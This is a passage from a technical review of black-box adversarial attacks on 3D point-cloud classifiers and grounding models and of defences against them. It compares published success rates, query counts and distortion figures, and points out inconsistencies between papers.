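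The second change is to the way the cloud moves along the boundary. Instead of stepping away from the boundary and blending back, the attacker searches along a semicircle, an idea from a 2021 image attack called SurFree. The semicircle runs between the original cloud $P_s$ and the current adversarial cloud $P_b$, with the line between them as its diameter. If u is the direction from $P_s$ to $P_b$, and ξ is another direction of length 1, the point on the semicircle in direction ξ is

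$$P_c = P_s + \|P_b - P_s\|\,(\xi\cdot u)\,\xi$$

The candidate's distance from the original is the old distance times the cosine of the angle between ξ and u. At 30°, the candidate is 13% closer to the original, and at 60° it is half as far away. Every candidate on the semicircle is therefore an improvement if it still fools the target. The attacker turns ξ away from u, towards the estimated normal, until the attack fails, and then uses binary search to find the last angle that works.

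On a flat boundary, this finds the closest adversarial point in one round if the normal is accurate. In the earlier example, the original was at (0, 0), the boundary at a horizontal position of 1, and the adversarial input at (1, 1). The semicircle between the two inputs crosses the boundary at (1, 0), while HopSkipJump's round only reached (1, 0.67). But with 30 random tests, the cosine between the estimated and true normals is only about 0.08 for a point cloud. The attack therefore still needs many rounds, and it probably uses most of its queries to estimate normals.

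### What each change contributes

The tests of the extended attack use 250 objects from ModelNet40, 25 from each of ten classes, all of which the target models first classified correctly. The attacks are targeted, so they succeed only if the model gives the class the attacker chose. (Some reported rates, such as 94.2%, can't come from 250 single attacks. The researchers may have aimed each object at several classes, as Xiang and colleagues did in 2018.)

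With the rest of the extended attack unchanged, coordinate blending reaches 82.4% success on PointNet with a Hausdorff distance of 0.0354, while spectral blending reaches 100% with a distance of 0.0123. Starting from random noise gives 86.1% and 0.0371, so coordinate blending is again no better than starting from noise.

The spectral version in this comparison also has learned weights, however. The next table adds the changes more gradually, also on PointNet.

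| Blending | Weights | Walks | Search | Success (%) | Hausdorff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate | fixed | coordinate | binary | 82.8 | 0.0634 |
| Spectral | fixed | coordinate | binary | 83.5 | 0.0274 |
| Spectral | fixed | both | binary | 92.7 | 0.0144 |
| Spectral | learned | coordinate | binary | 95.1 | 0.0207 |
| Spectral | learned | both | binary | 100 | 0.0141 |
| Spectral | fixed | both | semicircle | 100 | 0.0155 |
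| Spectral | learned | both | semicircle | 100 | 0.0123 |

Spectral blending with fixed weights more than halves the distortion but hardly changes the success rate. On PAConv, it even lowers the success rate, from 79.4% to 72.9%. Learned weights and the second kind of walk raise the success rate more. Spectral blending is therefore useful mainly because it preserves the shape.

The third row is essentially 3DHacker, and its success rate is 92.7%, but elsewhere the same paper lists 3DHacker at 100%, using the distortion figures from 2023. The original 3DHacker counts any wrong label as a success, which could explain the difference. If so, the main comparison is between a targeted attack and an untargeted one, and the extended attack's improvement over 3DHacker is probably larger than it looks.

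With fixed weights and everything else in place, the attack succeeds 100% of the time in the table above but only 92.7% of the time in a separate test of the weights. These results contradict each other, so although the rankings are plausible, small differences between rows don't mean much.

Compared with SI-Adv, which uses the model's scores, the extended attack has a much smaller Hausdorff distance on PointNet (0.0123 against 0.0431) but a larger Chamfer distance (0.0011 against 0.0003). SI-Adv moves a few points a long way, while the label-only attack moves every point a little. The paper squares its Hausdorff distances, so 0.0123 means the farthest point is about 0.11 from the original cloud. That is roughly the distance between neighboring points when 1,024 points are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1, so these clouds probably look slightly rough but have no obvious spikes.

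### How many queries it takes

The extended attack needs an average of 2,405 queries on PointNet, 2,660 on DGCNN and 2,800 on PointNet++. Finding the first point on the boundary takes only 124 to 156 of these, and the rest go into reducing the distortion. An attacker with fewer queries gets a worse cloud, as the results for PointNet show:

| Queries allowed | Success (%) | Hausdorff | Chamfer |
|---|---|---|---|
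| 500 | 82.4 | 0.0354 | 0.0058 |
| 1,000 | 94.2 | 0.0216 | 0.0024 |
| 2,000 | 100 | 0.0148 | 0.0016 |
| 2,405 | 100 | 0.0123 | 0.0011 |
| 4,000 | 100 | 0.0105 | 0.0009 |

In the first row, the boundary attack fails on 17.6% of attempts after 500 queries, even though it reaches the boundary after 124 queries on average and has a cloud that fools the target from then on. This makes sense only if some objects take far longer to reach the boundary, or if a success must also stay below some limit on distortion, which the paper doesn't specify for this test. The row also has exactly the same success rate and Hausdorff distance as coordinate blending in the earlier test, but a different Chamfer distance. Two such matches are unlikely to be a coincidence, so one pair of figures may be a copying error.

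The total of 2,405 queries doesn't fit the stated settings either. Running 100 rounds with $30\sqrt t$ random tests in round t would take about 20,000 queries, and 2,405 would run out after about 23 rounds. The researchers may have used fewer tests per round or stopped most attacks early.

*Hard-Label Black-Box Attacks on 3D Point Clouds* reports that its own attack uses 2,405 queries with the semicircular search and 100 rounds, and 13,392 with the older binary search and 200 rounds. The larger figure fits 3DHacker's published settings well. At 50 tests per round, 200 rounds take 10,000 queries, which leaves about 17 per round for the binary search. The original 3DHacker therefore probably needs about as many queries.

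By either figure, attacking with labels takes far more queries than attacking with scores. SI-Adv needed an average of 29.9 queries on PointNet, about one-eightieth of 2,405. But SI-Adv accepts any wrong class, uses a surrogate and stops as soon as the label changes. A targeted SI-Adv that kept reducing the distortion after it succeeded would be a fairer comparison.

The number of queries is in line with that of label-only attacks on images. On CIFAR-10 images, which have as many values as these clouds, targeted HopSkipJump needed 5,000 to 10,000 queries to match white-box attacks. At the $2.40 per thousand queries that Ilyas and colleagues mention for an image service, the point-cloud attack's 2,405 queries would cost less than $6. They would take 80 seconds at the 1,800 requests per minute that Chen and colleagues report Google's image service allowed. An operator who watches for thousands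 of nearly identical shapes would be a bigger obstacle than the price.

### Planting an object in a room

*Seeing is Not Believing* (Liu and Hu, 2025) applies the same kind of search to 3D grounding models, which take a scan of an indoor scene and a description such as "the red chair in the middle of the room", and return a box around the described object. The attack adds a new object to the scene to try to make the model choose it instead.

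The attacker takes an ordinary object from ScanObjectNN, shrinks it, and adjusts its number of points to match the scan's density. A Hough transform, which finds the planes that pass through the most points, locates floors, tabletops and other flat surfaces. The attacker places the object on the plane nearest the target and lines it up with the target's centre.

The attacker then slightly alters the planted object's shape over 50 rounds of 100 random tests each. A test succeeds if the volume shared by the predicted box and the planted object's box is more than 60% of their combined volume. The attacker estimates the direction of change in a similar way to HopSkipJump, but takes larger steps when the share of successful tests has risen since the previous round. The attacker optimises a single object over about 200 scenes and can then put it into new scenes without further queries.

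Seven models all became much less accurate. The table shows four of them, with accuracy in percent before and after the attack. For ScanRefer, a prediction is correct if its box overlaps the true one by at least 25%, and the two columns separate scenes with one object of the described kind from scenes with several. (ScanRefer is also the name of one of the models.)

| Model | ScanRefer, one such object | ScanRefer, several | Nr3D | Sr3D |
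|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScanRefer | 67.6 → 15.3 | 32.1 → 8.6 | 34.2 → 11.1 | 35.7 → 11.6 |
| 3D-SPS | 81.6 → 19.3 | 39.5 → 12.9 | 51.5 → 16.2 | 62.6 → 19.1 |
| ViL3DRel | 81.6 → 18.7 | 40.3 → 13.6 | 64.4 → 21.3 | 72.8 → 24.8 |
| EDA | 85.8 → 20.6 | 49.1 → 15.4 | 53.7 → 16.4 | 68.5 → 23.0 |

HopSkipJump also works in this setting, though less well. In the supplement to *Seeing is Not Believing* (2025), it cuts 3D-SPS's accuracy from 81.6% to 43.3% on scenes with only one object of the described kind, while the new attack cuts it to 19.3%.

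The results don't show how much of the drop in accuracy comes from altering the object's shape, because Liu and Hu don't report accuracy with the unaltered object. An extra object close to the target could confuse a model by itself, particularly if the description depends on what is nearby. The alterations are also tiny, with Chamfer distances of at most 0.0009. The tests of LiDAttack did include a control with an unaltered object.

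Blocking the view of the target can't be the main cause, because EDA's overall accuracy was still only 18.4% when the planted object stood at a random place far from the target, compared with 16.0% for the usual position. The choice of object also made little difference, as three different objects all left the overall accuracy of 3D-SPS, ViL3DRel and EDA between 11.8% and 16.0%. This could mean that the search can make almost any object adversarial, or that almost any added object causes most of the drop in accuracy even when unaltered.

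The number of queries is also unclear. Fifty rounds of 100 tests make 5,000 altered versions of the object. If the attacker tries each version in all 200 scenes, the total is a million queries, far more than the attack on a single point cloud uses. The attacker needs to make these queries only once, and using fewer scenes makes the object less effective. EDA's accuracy under attack was 26.2% with 100 scenes and 16.0% with 200, but 300 scenes lowered it only to 15.5%.

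## How defences change black-box success rates

Nearly all the success rates so far are for undefended models. A defender can clean each point cloud before classifying it, or train the model to resist attacks. Both can stop some attacks, but they can also cause errors, which published success rates often don't separate from the errors caused by the attack.

### Four common defences

Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *APC*, compare a new defence with several older ones. The simplest is random point removal, usually called simple random sampling (SRS). Their version, described in the supplement, deletes 500 of the 1,024 points. If an attack depends on one stray point, that point has about a 51% chance of remaining.

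Statistical outlier removal (SOR) deletes isolated points. For each point, it computes $d_i$, the average distance to the k nearest neighbours, and deletes the point if

$$d_i > \mu + \alpha\sigma$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all these distances. Jung and colleagues use k = 2 and α = 1.1.

Suppose a cloud has six points, five with an average distance of 0.1 and a stray one with 0.4. The mean is 0.15, the standard deviation is about 0.11, and the threshold is 0.27, so SOR deletes the stray point. But if three of the six points have a distance of 0.4, the mean rises to 0.25, the standard deviation to 0.15 and the threshold to 0.415, so SOR deletes nothing. SOR works best when an attack moves a few points a long way, and can miss an attack that roughens the whole cloud.

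DUP-Net applies SOR, then uses a separate network to upsample the cloud to four times as many points. Across eleven attacks on PointNet, Jung and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 6.0% without a defence, 65.8% with SOR alone, 55.3% with upsampling alone and 72.3% with both.

Adversarial training changes the model rather than the input, by including adversarial clouds in the training data. It adds no computation when the model classifies a cloud, but each model needs its own adversarial training.

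These defences stop different attacks. Huang and colleagues tested four white-box attacks on PointNet, including a white-box version of their own attack, SI-Adv, which slides points along the surface. The table shows success rates in percent.

| Attack | No defence | SOR | DUP-Net | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D-Adv | 99.9 | 12.0 | 12.3 | 94.8 |
| AdvPC | 99.8 | 33.6 | 29.0 | 78.6 |
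| GeoA³ | 100 | 69.6 | 73.7 | 99.6 |
| SI-Adv, white-box | 99.8 | 97.4 | 95.8 | 90.0 |

Statistical outlier removal (SOR) cuts the success rate of 3D-Adv to almost zero but hardly affects SI-Adv, which leaves fewer outliers. Adversarial training lowers SI-Adv's success rate more than 3D-Adv's, but it doesn't stop any of these attacks.

Defences affect transfer and query attacks differently. A transfer attack gets one attempt, which fails if the defence removes the changes it relied on. In a query attack, every test cloud passes through the defence, so the attacker can learn from the model's outputs which changes survive. The attacker still wastes queries on moving points that statistical outlier removal (SOR) then deletes, and simple random sampling (SRS) makes the scores noisy if it draws a new sample for each query.

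### Transfer attacks that do better against a defence

Tang and colleagues, who introduced the latent-space attack CoSA, also tested transfer to defended models. The table shows the success rates, in percent, of attacks crafted on PointNet and tested on DGCNN, using ModelNet40 and ε = 0.18.

| Attack | No defence | SRS | SOR | DUP-Net | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D-Adv | 1.4 | 11.9 | 11.5 | 12.7 | 7.0 |
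| KNN | 6.0 | 29.6 | 17.9 | 19.9 | 10.9 |
| AdvPC | 22.4 | 23.7 | 16.4 | 19.5 | 10.7 |
| AOF | 29.4 | 46.1 | 36.1 | 35.6 | 19.6 |
| PF-Attack | 24.8 | 25.1 | 25.5 | 21.7 | 11.3 |
| CFG | 39.3 | 44.2 | 41.1 | 42.0 | 23.1 |
| CoSA | 55.1 | 58.2 | 55.2 | 54.7 | 30.1 |

All seven attacks succeed more often against SRS than against no defence. 3D-Adv's success rate rises more than eightfold, although deleting random points is unlikely to make its tiny changes more harmful. The increases probably occur because DGCNN makes more mistakes when half the points are missing, and the table includes those mistakes as successful attacks.

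Jung and colleagues' figures for clean clouds allow a rough test. Their DGCNN classified 90.1% of these clouds correctly without a defence and 79.3% with SRS. SRS therefore turned at least 12.0% (10.8/90.1) of the correct classifications into errors, almost the same as the 11.9% that Tang and colleagues report for 3D-Adv.

The explanation fits the other defences less well. In Jung and colleagues' tests, SOR lowered DGCNN's clean accuracy only to 87.5%, which implies about 3% new errors, not 11.5%. Tang and colleagues may have counted ordinary errors in the defended tests but not in the undefended ones. DGCNN normally misclassifies about 7% of ModelNet40, so including those errors would account for most of the remaining gap. DUP-Net lowered clean accuracy to 54.2%, which implies about 40% new errors, far more than the 12.7% in the table. The two groups' versions of DUP-Net must have affected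 DGCNN very differently.

Defence errors can't explain every increase under SRS either. If SRS turned 12.0% of the correct answers into errors at random and didn't otherwise affect the attacks, the success rates would be 13.2% for 3D-Adv, 46.6% for CFG and 60.5% for CoSA, all close to the rates in the table. KNN would reach only 17.3%, but its actual rate is 29.6%. Perhaps many KNN clouds are close to DGCNN's decision boundary, so losing some points is enough to change the label. Tang and colleagues also seem to have taken KNN's undefended rate from earlier work. If so, KNN's rates with and without SRS come from different DGCNNs.

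A separate problem is that, for six of the seven attacks, the success rate against adversarial training is 0.55 times the rate against DUP-Net, to two decimal places. The two defences have little in common, so it is hard to see how independent measurements could produce such a constant ratio. The fall in CoSA's success rate from 55.1% to 30.1% needs replication before it can be treated as good evidence for adversarial training.

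### Why clean accuracy under defence matters

Suppose a model classifies 100 clean clouds correctly, and an attack makes it misclassify two of them. With a defence in place, the model misclassifies 12 of the clean clouds and 13 of the attacked ones. The attack's success rate has risen from 2% to 13%, but the attack has added only one error to the 12 that the defence causes by itself. Without the figure for clean clouds, a reader could wrongly conclude that the attack had beaten the defence.

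When Jung and colleagues attacked DGCNN with 3D-Adv, accuracy fell to 4.3% without a defence and was 51.8% with DUP-Net. DGCNN with DUP-Net therefore misclassified 48.2% of the attacked clouds, but it also misclassified 45.8% of clean ones. DUP-Net removed nearly all of the attack's effect but caused most of the remaining errors itself, so the 48.2% error rate overstates the attack's success.

The loss of clean accuracy depends on the model. DUP-Net lowered PointNet's clean accuracy by only 2.1 percentage points. DGCNN probably loses more because, unlike PointNet, it links each point to its 20 nearest neighbours, which cover a much smaller patch of the surface once the cloud has four times as many points.

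How much a defence lowers clean accuracy can depend on the dataset. IF-Defense, which reconstructs the object's surface with a neural network and moves the points onto it, reduced PointNet's clean accuracy only from 87.6% to 84.8% on ModelNet40. On the easiest version of ScanObjectNN, it reduced clean accuracy from 80.4% to 43.3%, perhaps because real scans have holes and noise that the reconstruction network handles badly.

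### Query attacks on defended models

Huang and colleagues tested the query version of SI-Adv on three defended models. Each cell shows the success rate and the average number of queries.

| Defence | PAConv | SimpleView | PointNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100%, 53.9 | 100%, 101.6 | 99.9%, 29.9 |
| 30% of points dropped at random | 75.4%, 651.6 | 51.1%, 1,090.6 | 96.9%, 150.9 |
| 50% of points dropped at random | 84.4%, 466.1 | 63.7%, 850.0 | 93.6%, 260.1 |
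| SOR | 49.2%, 1,187.6 | 93.3%, 576.0 | 89.7%, 638.9 |

On PAConv, SOR halves the success rate and multiplies the average number of queries by 22. Most of that increase probably comes from failed attacks, which use up to 2,049 queries each. If every failed attack reached this limit, the successful ones averaged about 300 queries, still five to six times as many as without SOR. Sliding a point by 0.32 near an edge can leave it isolated in empty space. SOR then deletes the point, and the attacker learns little from the query.

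Dropping half the points seems to protect PAConv and SimpleView less than dropping 30%. Huang and colleagues attribute this to a greater loss of accuracy on clean clouds. If the model misclassifies a clean cloud, the attack counts as a success after one query, which raises the success rate and lowers the average number of queries. They don't report the accuracy on clean clouds, which would show how often this happened.

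*Hard-Label Black-Box Attacks on 3D Point Clouds* reports a success rate of 94.4% for SI-Adv on PAConv with SOR, almost twice the 49.2% that Huang and colleagues report. Its tests use newly trained models, correctly classified point clouds and targeted attacks. Using correctly classified clouds and targeted attacks should make success less likely, so neither explains the higher rate.

With 30% of the points randomly dropped, SI-Adv succeeded on PAConv 73.6% of the time in this paper and 75.4% in Huang and colleagues' tests. The attack and the two PAConvs therefore seem comparable, and the large gap appears only with SOR. The most likely cause is a different SOR setting. In the six-point example, raising α from 1.1 to 3 would raise the threshold from 0.27 to 0.49, so SOR would keep the stray point.

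Another possible explanation is that Huang and colleagues scaled their clouds to fit a unit cube, while the later paper used a unit ball. If the ball has radius 1 and the step stayed at 0.32, each move in the later paper was about half as large relative to the object, so it was less likely to create an outlier.

Results for GeoA³ also suggest that SOR varies between papers. With SOR in place, GeoA³ fooled PointNet 69.6% of the time in Huang and colleagues' tests, but Jung and colleagues' PointNet misclassified only 34.2% of GeoA³ clouds. Wen and colleagues found that GeoA³'s success depended strongly on how many isolated points a defence deleted, so a paper that tests SOR should report k, α and the average number of deleted points.

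The paper also compares SI-Adv with 3DHacker and its extended version, two label-only attacks that blend shapes by frequency. UPP and N2S3D are newer defences that remove noise from the point cloud. Each cell gives the percentage success rates of SI-Adv, 3DHacker and the extended attack, in that order.

| Defence | PointNet | DGCNN | PAConv |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOR | 89.7 / 90.4 / 93.8 | 72.0 / 85.4 / 88.3 | 94.4 / 95.5 / 97.7 |
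| 30% of points dropped | 96.9 / 97.2 / 99.1 | 71.2 / 78.5 / 85.7 | 73.6 / 95.2 / 96.4 |
| UPP | 70.4 / 80.2 / 88.1 | 58.3 / 68.9 / 78.2 | 72.5 / 85.4 / 92.5 |
| N2S3D | 65.8 / 78.4 / 91.2 | 50.7 / 75.6 / 85.4 | 68.4 / 82.1 / 94.6 |

The SI-Adv results for PointNet with SOR and random dropping were probably taken from Huang and colleagues, because the success rates and Hausdorff distances are the same. Those results come from an untargeted attack, so the comparison on PointNet is unfair to the targeted label-only attack.

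Even so, the extended attack, which receives only labels, did best against every defence in the table. Its small movements leave fewer outliers. It also keeps only changes that preserve the wrong label, so if a defence always treats the same cloud the same way, as SOR does, later steps can't undo a success. Such a defence can only force the attacker to accept more distortion or use more queries. With SOR on PointNet, the extended attack's $\ell_2$ movement rose from 0.81 to 0.93, while SI-Adv's rose from 0.94 to 3.02.

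### Recent defences and two kinds of transfer

Like attacks, defences can transfer between models, as when a cleaning network trained with one model also protects another. Papers on defences sometimes report only this kind of transfer, and those results don't show how well the defence stops transfer attacks.

Jung and colleagues' APC is a small network that uses each point's neighbourhood and the whole shape to predict a corrective shift for every point. They train it on pairs of clean and attacked clouds, using two attacks that shift points, KNN and HiT, and one that deletes them. The training loss favours corrected clouds that the classifier labels correctly, that have a small Chamfer distance from the clean cloud, and whose classifier features are close to the clean cloud's.

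APC generalises better when it is trained on several attacks. Versions trained on a single attack reached 86.2% accuracy against that attack but averaged 74.8% against the others. When APC was trained on all three, average accuracy on ModelNet40 across eleven attacks was 84.7% for PointNet and 83.4% for DGCNN. Clean accuracy was 86.6% for PointNet and 87.4% for DGCNN, so the defence itself causes few errors. APC cleans one cloud in 0.002 seconds, compared with 3.2 seconds for IF-Defense.

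APC also transfers between models, except to PointNet. DGCNN averaged 81.5% accuracy with a version of APC trained with PointNet, close to the 83.4% it averaged with a version trained with DGCNN itself. But PointNet averaged only 77.2% with versions trained with PointNet++ or DGCNN, less than the 80.6% it averaged with IF-Defense. These tests show that APC can protect a classifier it wasn't trained with. However, the attacker always made the clouds for the model under attack, so the tests don't measure APC's effect on attacks from a surrogate.

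*Multimodal Robust Prompt Distillation for 3D Point Cloud Models* (Gu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tests a defence against transferred attacks. The target model compares a point cloud with text descriptions of the classes. The defence adds a few learned inputs, called prompts, and trains them to match the features of three other models, which process depth images, text and point clouds. The training data include clouds attacked with PGD, so the method is partly adversarial training. The black-box test uses clouds made to fool PointNet++. The table gives accuracy in percent on ModelNet40.

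| Defence | Clean clouds | Average over eight attacks | AOF | AdvPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0 | 46.9 | 20.6 | 18.6 |
| SRS | 55.8 | 37.8 | 17.4 | 17.0 |
| IF-Defense | 62.9 | 53.3 | 40.8 | 38.1 |
| Adversarial training | 90.0 | 62.4 | 38.1 | 29.3 |
| Prompt distillation | 90.5 | 65.7 | 36.2 | 26.4 |

Prompt distillation has the highest average accuracy, but much of the gain comes from better accuracy on clean clouds. Accuracy under attack is 66% of clean accuracy without a defence, 69% with adversarial training, 73% with prompt distillation and 85% with IF-Defense. IF-Defense also has the highest accuracy against AOF and AdvPC, two attacks designed to transfer, even though it misclassifies more than a third of clean clouds.

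The average includes two attacks that barely work. PGD reduced the accuracy of PointNet++, the surrogate model it was attacking, only from 92.1% to 89.8%, and deleting 200 points reduced it to 88.6%. Point clouds that don't fool the surrogate are a weak test of transfer. AOF and AdvPC cut the surrogate's accuracy to 1.5% and 3.8%, so their columns are better evidence of how the defences handle a serious attack.

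### Attacks designed around the defence

An adaptive attack takes the defence into account. SRS deletes random points, so the attacker can average the gradient over many random subsets to keep the adversarial cloud from depending on particular points. Against SOR, the attacker can penalise isolated points or compute gradients only through the points that SOR keeps. Against a cleaning network, the attacker can treat the network and the classifier as one larger model.

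Such attacks have already overturned promising results for point-cloud defences. Sun and colleagues, for example, cut accuracy to zero despite the DUP-Net defence. Their attack was white-box, but a black-box attacker who sends queries through the defence also gets feedback from the defence and model together.

Jung and colleagues don't report an attack on APC and its classifier together, so APC's 84.7% accuracy on PointNet is best read as a measure of protection against attackers who don't know about APC. An adaptive white-box test would be straightforward because, apart from an initial SOR step, APC is an ordinary neural network that gradients can pass through. Running SI-Adv through APC would show how many extra queries a black-box attacker needs because of the defence.

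Jung and colleagues' figures for adversarial training probably have the same limitation. Their retrained PointNet correctly classified 86.0% of 3D-Adv clouds and 85.9% of clean clouds, but in Huang and colleagues' tests, 3D-Adv fooled an adversarially trained PointNet 94.8% of the time. Jung and colleagues probably made their clouds for the original PointNet and reused them on the retrained one. That would make the test a transfer attack between two PointNets, and 3D-Adv has consistently performed poorly in such attacks.

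### Misleading the attacker with altered scores

Point-cloud defences mostly change the input or the model. Several image defences against query attacks instead change the scores the model returns. Javeri and colleagues propose one called gradient confusion, which makes the scores point the attacker in the wrong direction.

Let f be the true gap between the model's top two scores and $\tilde f$ the gap that the attacker sees. The defence looks for altered scores that minimise

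$$\big\langle \nabla_x f(x),\; \nabla_x \tilde f(x) \big\rangle \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|M(x)-\tilde M(x)\|_1 \le \xi$$

where M(x) and $\tilde M(x)$ are the original and altered lists of class probabilities. The limit ξ is 0.5 in the experiments. If a small change to the image really narrows the gap from 0.50 to 0.48, the altered scores might show it widening from 0.40 to 0.42. An attacker using random search would then discard a useful change. The defence never changes the top class, so ordinary accuracy stays the same.

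The table shows how Square Attack did on CIFAR-10 images, with a limit of 1,000 queries and pixel changes of up to 0.05.

| Defence | Success (%) | Average queries, successes only | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4 | 112 | – |
| Random noise added to the image | 80.5 | 179 | 1 |
| Random scaling of the scores (RLS) | 47.3 | 91 | 0 |
| Scores reshaped to reverse local slopes (AAA) | 43.4 | 82 | 0.1 |
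| Gradient confusion | 30.7 | 11 | 0 |

Adding noise to the image is the closest equivalent of SRS, and it gives the weakest protection here. A defence that makes an attack harder can lower or raise the average number of queries, depending on whether failed attacks are counted. With gradient confusion, the average fell from 112 to 11 because only attacks on the easiest images still succeeded within the query limit. SI-Adv's average on PAConv rose to 1,187.6 under defence because it apparently included the failures.

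Javeri and colleagues also tried two adaptive attacks on ImageNet images classified by a transformer. The better one succeeded 30.1% of the time against gradient confusion, while the best attacks on RLS and AAA succeeded 36.2% and 40.5% of the time. However, the ordinary Square Attack succeeded 33.8% of the time against gradient confusion on the same model, so these adaptive attacks were not well suited to it. One of them averages repeated answers to remove randomness, but gradient confusion always returns the same scores for the same image.

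An attacker can get around the defence more simply by ignoring the scores. The defence never changes the top class, so a label-only attack such as HopSkipJump receives the same labels as it would from an undefended model. A transfer attack computed entirely on a surrogate is also unaffected.

Gradient confusion doesn't need a pixel grid, so it could in principle protect a point-cloud classifier, but Javeri and colleagues tested it only on images. Their mathematical guarantee for random search weakens as the attacker's steps get longer, and SI-Adv takes long steps. DGCNN's output can jump when a point's nearest neighbours change, which might also make the computed gradients less useful. If the defence works on point clouds, it could force attackers to rely on labels, which takes far more queries.
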